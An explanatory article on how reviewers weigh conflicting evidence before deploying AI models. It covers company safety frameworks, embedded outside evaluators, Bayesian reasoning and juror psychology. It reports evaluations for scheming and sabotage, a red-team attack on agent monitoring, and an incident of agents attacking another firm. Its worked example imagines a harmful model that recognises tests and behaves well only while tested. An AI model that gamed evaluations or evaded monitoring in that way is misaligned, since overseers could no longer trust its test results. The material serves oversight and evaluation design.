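# How human reviewers weigh mixed evidence when deciding whether to deploy an AI model

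## What a deployment review decides, and on what evidence

In a deployment review, people examine evidence about an AI model and decide whether to release it and on what conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each review their own models under rules they wrote themselves. They publish part of the evidence in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the model behaved in tests and what protections are in place.

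The people who approve a release typically get test scores, reports from colleagues who tried to break the model, a few findings about its inner workings, staff surveys, and memos that argue for a conclusion. Some of this material will usually conflict with the rest. Psychologists studied how people weigh conflicting evidence, mostly in jurors, long before anyone had to approve a language model.

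### The material

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of a model that yields a score or a pass or fail. The July 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) includes an example. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend). Apollo compared it with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before its release. Because evals are repeatable, a tester can give an older model the same tasks and see whether the behaviour has changed.

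Red-team evidence is what people or systems found when they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Red-teamers often attack the protections around a model as well. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use. If the attacker finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried.

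Interpretability evidence is about what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes cases from training in which the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing a different one. Researchers found that internal features they associate with panic and anxiety were active at those moments. It is unclear how reviewers should use this finding when deciding whether to release the model.

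Some of what reviewers rely on, especially expert judgment, fits none of these categories. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

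### How evidence can be mixed

Evidence is mixed when items support different conclusions, or when they agree but differ in quality or in the questions they address. These situations call for different responses, so a reviewer who treats them all as "some good signs, some bad" will make mistakes.

The evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research pointed in different directions. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.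 A yes-or-no answer to whether the speed-up has reached two would leave out most of this information.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, and relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had arrived since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's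 evidence alone.

Pieces of evidence can also seem to conflict when they measure different things. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of, among other things, long-running autonomous work, scheming, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. A reassuring result on scheming doesn't offset a worrying one on hacking, since a model that never deceives its user can still help that user break into a network. The tests may also cover different systems, such as a model on its own or an agent, which is a model joined to other software called a harness. In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A score for the model alone may therefore be a poor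 guide to the product that people will use.

In its later assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments can both be right, because how much risk a model poses and whether it has crossed a warning threshold are separate questions, though they are easily confused.

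### Thresholds set in advance

A company that decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing the results can talk itself into almost any release. Thresholds are meant to guard against this. A threshold describes a capability that calls for stronger protections once a model has it.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response includes classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

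Anthropic will consider its models to have reached the threshold for automated research if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates, for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research, to at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help.

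Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two such years it grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate means roughly 81-fold growth in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of this.

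Besides doing the arithmetic, reviewers must find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This judgment is less exact than the arithmetic because it concerns causation, which no benchmark score can settle. Thresholds are set in advance, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. Reviewers therefore still have to weigh the evidence.

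### Who recommends and who approves

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, staff compiled a Capability Report after testing a model that seemed to fall short of the thresholds. In it they set out their findings, argued that the model was still far enough below the relevant threshold, and recommended what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision, therefore received the evidence in a report in which staff also argued for one of the possible answers.

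Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models and explain its reasoning on whether the benefits of training and deploying them justify the risks. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because it thinks the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. Competitors' conduct is therefore part of the decision, along with the evidence about the model. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

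OpenAI set out its procedure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then can recommend deployment, more testing of the safeguards, stronger safeguards, or different conditions of release. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

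Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework describe early warning tests designed to trigger an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release.

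In all three companies, people inside the firm both prepare the case and rule on it. Besides approving or rejecting a release, they can release the model with extra filters, open some capabilities only to vetted users, or hold the model back while engineers improve the safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where its policy does not require a pause. The intermediate options make the weighing harder in one respect, because a reviewer has to judge both how large the risk is and how much a given safeguard would change it.

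### The outside reviewers of late 2026

Outside testers had worked on models before release for years, and OpenAI dates its own use of them to GPT-4, but they mostly saw a nearly finished model for a short time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why this was too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public gets it. Many also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo's main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

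METR had already carried out a broader assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered a fixed period and was not tied to any one release.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into each category. The categories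 include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the company, as quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a defined task:

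- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. As described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are examining whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
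- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards.
- Goodfire is contributing interpretability work, chiefly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask these assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Individual agreements add further limits. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for evidence behind a conclusion to be removed, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests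 for further access, and that Transluce may publish nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings. Transluce also wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that outsiders learn what the documents leave out by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to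 deepen the relationships over time.

An outside reviewer can get deeper access to evidence without the public seeing more of it. METR's first large study from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published with its highest-level conclusions about risk intact, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Outside readers therefore have METR's interpretation of ambiguous evidence but cannot test other interpretations.

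A committee of the British parliament asked for the full text of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted passages could accelerate other developers. Its head of UK and Ireland gave this reason in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the passages, but not a reason to refuse to share them confidentially with a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

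## What it means to weigh evidence correctly

A reviewer can misweigh evidence only if the evidence has a correct weight. Probability theory gives the most exact account of that weight: a reviewer misweighs an item by giving it more or less influence than its likelihood ratio and its dependence on other items justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), this remains a minority view among legal scholars as an account of trials. Its advantage is that anyone can trace a wrong conclusion back to the step that caused it.

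### Odds and likelihood ratios

Let H be the hypothesis that a model will cause serious harm in use. Before seeing any test results, a reviewer gives H a 10% probability. The prior odds are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, which here is 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.

Then an item of evidence arrives. Its likelihood ratio is how probable that item is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds once the reviewer has taken the item into account:

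posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 3 (0.33) give a probability of 0.33 / 1.33, which is 25%.

The ratio needs both probabilities, and people often ask for only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prosecutor who points out that a child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, the claim that harmless models hardly ever write transcripts like this one is incomplete without an estimate of how often harmful models write them.

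People can also easily mistake the strength of the evidence for the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the person who left a bloodstain is certain to match it, and 5% of other people would match by chance. A juror may conclude that a defendant who matches is 95% likely to have left the stain. The match is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, but if the prior probability was 1%, the match raises it to only about 17%.

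### Direction, strength, credibility and amount

Reviewers tend to talk about all of these as "weight", although an item can score high on one and low on another.

The direction of the evidence depends on the ratio: above 1 favours H, and below 1 counts against it. Direction can be easy to misjudge. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared a model that answers 1% of test prompts harmfully with one that does so half as often. Over 520 prompts, the worse model should give about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three. If testers see exactly one, the result favours the better model by a factor of almost seven, even though a harmful answer feels like bad news.

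Evidence is stronger the further its likelihood ratio is from 1. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that result favours the better of those two models by a factor of about 14. If the rates being compared are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the better model by a factor of only about 1.3, which should barely change anyone's view. The strength of evidence from an attack depends on how much its success rate differs between unsafe and safe models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third.

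Credibility is how far the source can be trusted. A breath test may be accurate, but the officer who reports the result may be lying. Doubt about a source moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. If red-teamers would get an alarming transcript from 60% of harmful models and 20% of harmless ones, the ratio is 3. If there is also an even chance that the grading software was broken and marked every transcript as alarming, those figures become 80% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.33.

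The number of items on each side is a poor guide to what the evidence supports. In *Casing the Joint*, Van Leeuwen and Hampson modelled a Dutch supermarket robbery with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked claims with probabilities attached, and tried every combination of 16 items of evidence. When between 7 and 12 of the items favoured the prosecution, the probability of guilt could be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, depending on which items they were. A reviewer who only counts five good signs and two bad ones therefore learns very little about whether to deploy a model.

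The amount of evidence can also mean its completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes this from the value of single items and from whether the whole body of evidence is enough for a verdict. For example, every item in a murder case may point to the accused while the victim's body is still missing. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, suggested raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with a smaller power for less complete evidence. With a power of one half, a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2. This moves the conclusion back towards the prior, which in court protects the accused. In a deployment review with a low prior for harm, the same adjustment would favour release when the evidence of danger is incomplete. A reviewer who knows that an important test is missing would do better to ask for it.

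### An invented case

Suppose the reviewer who started at 10% receives a clean evaluation, an alarming red-team transcript, and an internal sign that the model recognises when someone is testing it. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if H | Probability if not H | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean evaluation | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Alarming transcript | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
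| Sign that the model recognises tests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The third item has real counterparts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations with Claude from users who had opted in. These numbers don't give the sign's likelihood ratio, which depends on how much more often harmful models show it than harmless ones.

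If the items are independent, the reviewer can multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of about 2.4 (0.53 × 3 × 1.5). Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become posterior odds of about 0.26, which is a probability of serious harm of about 21%.

Independence here means that, once you know whether H is true, learning one item doesn't help you predict the others. The third item breaks this condition. A harmful model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so it will probably pass. Suppose, among models that recognise tests, a clean result has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.95 if H is false. The ratio for the clean evaluation is then 0.95 instead of 0.53. The product rises to about 4.3, the posterior odds to 0.47, and the probability of harm to about 32%.

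The evaluation is as clean as before, but it now gives little reason for confidence. Kaur makes the same point about tests in general. To know how much evidence a failure to find harm provides, testers need to try their procedure on a reference model they know is capable of the harm. If the model under review notices tests and behaves differently in them, the success rate on the reference model will overstate how likely the procedure is to detect harm in the model under review, and the clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

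The 0.5 in the table of invented figures cannot be the pass rate of all harmful models, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of them both recognise the test and pass it. It must be the pass rate of harmful models that do not recognise tests, but the reviewer who arrived at 21% used it for a model that apparently does. Van Leeuwen and Hampson warn of this kind of error, in which each estimate in a case looks reasonable by itself but the estimates together imply something nobody believes.

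### Where the decision line falls

A reviewer who puts the probability of H at 21% or 32% still has to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes before deciding. Suppose wrongly deploying the model is three times as bad as wrongly holding it. The expected loss from deploying is then three times the probability of H, and the expected loss from holding is the probability that H is false. The two are equal when the probability of H is 25%.

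At 21%, the expected loss on this scale is 0.62 from deploying and 0.79 from holding, so the reviewer should deploy. At 32%, it is 0.96 from deploying and 0.68 from holding, so the reviewer should hold. Overlooking one dependence therefore reverses the decision, as it would for any loss ratio between about 2.1 and 3.8. If the ratio is lower, the reviewer should deploy in both cases, and if it is higher, the reviewer should hold in both.

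Kaplan, a legal scholar, used this reasoning in 1968 to set the standard of proof in criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. Kaur derives the corresponding rule for AI models. A regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow release only when the probability of elevated risk is below about 1%.

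Kaplan's version counts only the harm from mistakes. Later writers added the benefits of correct decisions, which would move the threshold for a model that does a lot of good if it is safe. Others object to letting the threshold move at all. Dworkin argued that accused people have a right to a consistent weighting of the harm of wrongful conviction, which a threshold that varied from case to case might violate. That objection depends on defendants' rights, so it has little force when the decision is about a product. Picinali's objection is more relevant to products. He argues that the harm a mistake would do is a reason for choosing one action over another, but not a reason to believe that the accused is guilty. Likewise, a reviewer who fears a catastrophe should lower the threshold for holding the model but not raise the estimate of the catastrophe's probability, because doing both would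 count the fear twice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The reviewer then receives a second clean evaluation, which covers the same behaviour as the first and is just as easy for the model to recognise as a test. A harmful model that passed the first by behaving well will almost certainly pass the second in the same way, so the new result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the probability of harm should stay at about 32%. A reviewer who treats the second evaluation as independent evidence will instead multiply the odds of harm by 0.53 again, arrive at a probability of 20%, and release the model.

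The English trial of Sally Clark is a well-known example of this error. Two of Clark's sons had died in infancy. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, testified that the chance of one such death from natural causes in an affluent family was 1 in 8,543, and squared the figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, and genetic or environmental factors may well make both deaths more likely in the same family. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

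Meadow's figure also has to be compared with the probability of a mother killing two babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough figure of 1 in 100 million for this, which also wrongly assumes independence. Even using Meadow's figure, natural causes are somewhat more likely than murder.

Evidence that looks varied can lose most of its value when the items depend on one another. In the robbery case, the court had an expert's finding on the brand of the car, a finding on its specific characteristics, and a witness who recognised it. Taken alone, the last two had likelihood ratios of 12 and 14. Had they been independent of each other and of the brand, they would have multiplied the odds of guilt by 168. In van Leeuwen and Hampson's model they raised the probability from 87% to 89%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Whichever item about the car was entered first accounted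 for most of the increase in probability, because all three concerned the same car.

The same problem can occur within a single evaluation, since testers often write many prompts as variations on a few templates. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the answers to prompts from the same template are. In Kaur's example, each template has 25 prompts and ρ is a modest 0.1. The divisor is then 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

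When the shared source is easy to identify, a cruder way to avoid double counting is to keep only one item from each source. *LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with language models, does this with items such as web pages that quote the same report. Keeping only one item discards whatever the others add. Two evaluations that share a flaw may still differ in other ways, and it is then better to ask how probable the pair of results is under each hypothesis.

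### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has a database of harmful and harmless models that would supply the 0.6 and 0.2 for the red-team transcript, and courts lack comparable data for most evidence. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, object that the priors and ratios are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

Even with a real statistic, people must choose which cases to count. If Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses in a town, a court could estimate a 75% chance that one of its buses caused an accident there, or it could count only the buses on that street or at that hour. Evaluators face the same choice whenever they ask how often "models like this one" turn out to be harmful.

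The second half of the objection is about false precision. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen summarise the worry that mathematics can hide the guesswork behind a figure, and that judges without statistical training may then give the figure too much weight. Parties in three Dutch criminal trials have presented probabilistic models of the whole case, twice for the prosecution and once for the defence. All three courts declined to use the models because they doubted the method's reliability.

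Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, reply that judges already make these estimates without stating them. Once a judge states a figure, the parties can challenge it, which they cannot do with a gut feeling. The paper also offers a way to arrive at a figure. Putting a hypothesis at 10% means judging it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. If you would rather bet on drawing a red ball than on the hypothesis, your figure is too high.

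Unstated weights are no less subjective than stated ones. A reviewer who writes "on balance the evidence is reassuring" has also assigned weights, but nobody can check them. Stating the weights doesn't make them accurate, though, and a committee might well be more impressed by "32%" than by "I'm rather worried".

Reviewers can best guard against false precision by varying the doubtful figures and checking whether the decision changes. In the invented case, if only the prior varies, the reviewer should deploy when it is below about 7% and hold when it is above about 12%, whether or not they account for the dependence. The dependence affects the decision only between those values. A committee that cannot agree on a prior may still agree that it falls below or above that range.

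Reviewers could also map how pieces of evidence depend on each other without assigning numbers. Hampson and van Leeuwen each drew a diagram of the robbery verdict before adding any probabilities. The diagrams captured the court's reasoning and revealed some hidden assumptions, but no probabilistic fallacies. When the two then added numbers, both had to redraw parts of their diagrams. One diagram had 23 elements and the other 52, which shows that the modellers were making judgements long before they added numbers. The experiment had only two modellers, who were also the researchers, so it provides little evidence about how a working committee would fare.

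Putting probabilities on evidence can reveal mistakes that a verbal description would hide. In the modellers' joint model, the evidence about the robber's gun had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The largest ratio, 141, was for the evidence of a witness who recognised the robber as her former partner only after hearing who the defendant was. Because the modellers had written the probabilities down, they could see that neither result matched what they believed about the evidence.

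### The rival standard

Many legal scholars think that weighing evidence means explaining it. In an inference to the best explanation, you consider the hypotheses that would account for the facts and accept the one that does so best. Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, note that people reason this way about everything from quantum physics to baseball, and apply the idea to trials. In their later work, which calls the theory relative plausibility, a court compares the two sides' explanations and decides whether one is sufficiently more plausible to meet the standard of proof. An explanation is more plausible if it is coherent, consistent and simple, covers the evidence, and fits what people already know about the world.

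The theory is attractive because it describes how people talk about evidence and doesn't require inventing numbers. For example, a husband's affair may be evidence that he murdered his wife. The value of that evidence depends on how it fits the rest of the story, such as whether the couple tolerated affairs, and statistics on unfaithful husbands who kill will not settle how well it fits.

In the invented case, the figures given put the probability of serious harm at 32%, so the model is about twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. A committee might still easily prefer the explanation that the model is dangerous and behaves well when it notices a test, because this accounts for all three items of evidence at once. The harmless explanation is less tidy, since it also supposes that the red-teamers pushed the model into a lurid role-play and that the model recognises tests because they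 look artificial.

Defenders of the explanatory standard can answer that fit with background knowledge is one of their criteria, and that this knowledge includes the rarity of harmful models. If so, the two standards may well agree. But the explanatory account has no rule for how much a low starting probability should count against a neat story, whereas Bayes' theorem provides one. The commentary *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* argues that fact-finders should use only explanatory criteria that are guides to truth. The choice of criteria seems to me the theory's weak point as a standard for reviewers, because coherence and simplicity can make an explanation attractive without making it true.

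The best explanation may also be the wrong one to act on. Critics object that in a criminal trial the best explanation may still fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, replies that fact-finders must also check whether it meets that standard. A deployment review can need the opposite adjustment, because a less likely explanation may be enough to justify holding the model. If the decision line is a 25% probability that the model is harmful, a reviewer should hold a model above that line even when the better-supported explanation is that it is harmless.

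The two camps also disagree about arguments with several steps. If a plaintiff has to prove two independent claims and each is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is 49%, so the plaintiff seems to have proved each claim but not the whole case. Explanationists take this as a sign that probability misdescribes legal proof. Lazic replies that the paradox goes away if one compares odds, since (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) is 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. But that figure compares the 49% chance that both claims are true with the 9% chance that both are false, and leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true. If a model is safe only when both its filters and its monitoring work, the reviewer needs the probability that both work, which is 49% if each has an independent 70% chance of working.

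Scholars disagree about how deeply the two theories conflict. Lazic argues that they answer different questions. Relative plausibility names the task, which is to compare explanations, and probability supplies a procedure for doing it, just as saying that a program sorts numbers is compatible with describing the steps it uses. The argument draws on the physicist Richard Cox's result that judgements of plausibility have to follow the rules of probability if they are to meet a few requirements of consistency, such as reaching the same answer whatever the order of the evidence. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, likewise accepts relative plausibility as a good description of what courts do and sees no conflict with Bayesian methods. Aitken, Taroni and Bozza, in *Evidence, probability and relative plausibility*, argue that probability can meet the explanationists' criticisms, including the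 criticism based on cases where both sides claim that the same evidence supports them.

Pardo and Allen reject this reconciliation and maintain that their theory explains legal proof better than its rivals do. Still, the explanationists concede that formal models can be useful, and the probabilists concede that choosing which statistics apply to a case takes judgement. The explanationists object mainly to treating a model's output as the correct value of the evidence.

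For a deployment review, the two standards agree on most of what matters. Both require a reviewer to compare H with a definite alternative and ask how well each accounts for the evidence. Both allow the reviewer to judge related items together, so neither justifies counting one badly flawed test twice. By either standard, the reviewer in the invented case should have noticed that a clean test is less reassuring when the model recognises tests.

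## How jurors turn evidence into a story

Likelihood ratios describe how people should weigh evidence. In the 1980s, psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors actually do it. According to their story model, a juror builds a causal narrative from the evidence and then chooses the verdict that best matches it. Each piece of testimony affects the verdict through its part in that narrative. Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Decisions?*, report that researchers still consider the model one of the most accurate accounts of how jurors decide on guilt.

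Much of the research used one murder trial, which Hastie's group re-enacted on film from the transcript of a real case. *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) used the same film and summarises it. Frank Johnson stabbed Alan Caldwell to death outside a bar. They had argued there earlier that day, and Caldwell had threatened Johnson with a straight razor. Johnson left, then came back in the evening with a friend and a fishing knife. Two prosecution witnesses said they saw Johnson stab downwards, and the razor was found folded in Caldwell's back pocket. Johnson said that Caldwell asked him outside, hit him, came at him with the razor and ran onto the knife. Jurors could choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty.

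### From testimony to verdict

Testimony reaches a juror in pieces and out of order, and it often leaves out what the people involved wanted or felt. In the first stage, the juror arranges the pieces into episodes in which an event gives someone a goal, the person acts on it, and consequences follow. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, write that jurors do this using their knowledge of similar events and their expectations about what a complete story contains. Jurors use those expectations to notice gaps in the story, which they fill by inference.

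The testimony in the Johnson trial did not establish whether Johnson had the knife with him during the first argument or went home to fetch it. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Psychology in the Jury Room*, upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had fetched it, which suggests premeditation. Working-class jurors who heard the same witnesses more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry a knife, which leaves room for self-defence.

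In the second stage, the juror learns the possible verdicts, mostly from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Each verdict is an abstract list of requirements about who acted, in what circumstances and in what state of mind, and jurors get one chance to learn it. They often interpret the legal terms by imagining the events. Hastie and Pennington give an example in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, where the instruction was that a person claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors frequently misread the law, concluding that a defendant who had done so would never have been at the scene, and that by being there he had lost the right to claim self-defence.

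In the third stage, the juror compares the story with the legal definition of each verdict. A juror may have to decide, for example, whether being pinned against a wall in the story amounts to being "unable to escape" in the legal definition. If the story does not meet every requirement of a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit. The juror therefore applies the standard of proof only after settling on what happened.

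### What makes a juror confident

Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, set out the qualities that lead a juror to accept a story and feel sure of it:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. A story of self-defence has to account for the folded razor in Caldwell's pocket.
- Completeness is whether the story has all the parts a juror expects, including the motives and plans that connect one event to the next.
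- Consistency is the absence of contradictions, either within the story or with evidence that the juror believes.
- Plausibility is how well the story fits what the juror knows about how such events usually go.
- Uniqueness is the lack of another coherent story that would explain the same evidence.

A story's coherence consists of its completeness, consistency and plausibility. A juror's confidence in the verdict also depends on how well the story fits it.

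Most of these qualities have a rough counterpart in probability theory. Coverage resembles the probability of the evidence if the story is true, and plausibility resembles the story's prior probability. A story that contradicts itself has a probability of zero. Uniqueness matters because strong rivals lower the probability of any one story, although a juror who hasn't thought of any rivals may feel as sure as one who has ruled them out.

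A juror can make a story more complete by inventing events. Adding an event can never make the whole story more probable, because everything in the shorter version must still be true. "Johnson went home for the knife, came back and killed Caldwell" cannot be more probable than "Johnson came back and killed Caldwell". The longer version can still be more convincing, because it explains how the knife got there.

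*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes an experiment in which mock jurors convicted in 48 to 54% of cases when the defence offered a weak story and in 42 to 45% when it offered none. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't establish that a weak story hurts the defence. But it gives some reason to doubt that a weak alternative makes people more careful about the main account.

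### Interviews and a surprise memory test

*Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) reports the first of the main experiments. People from jury pools watched a filmed murder trial and each decided on a verdict alone. The researchers then interviewed them at length about how they understood the evidence, the possible verdicts and the rules for reaching one. Their accounts of the evidence took the form of stories. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories or applied the standard of proof.

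As a group, the jurors correctly recalled 93% of the facts in the case, according to the Geophysical Institute. But 45% of the events they cited when explaining their verdicts had not appeared in the testimony. The jurors had inferred these events from their own experience and from assumptions about human nature and the people in the case.

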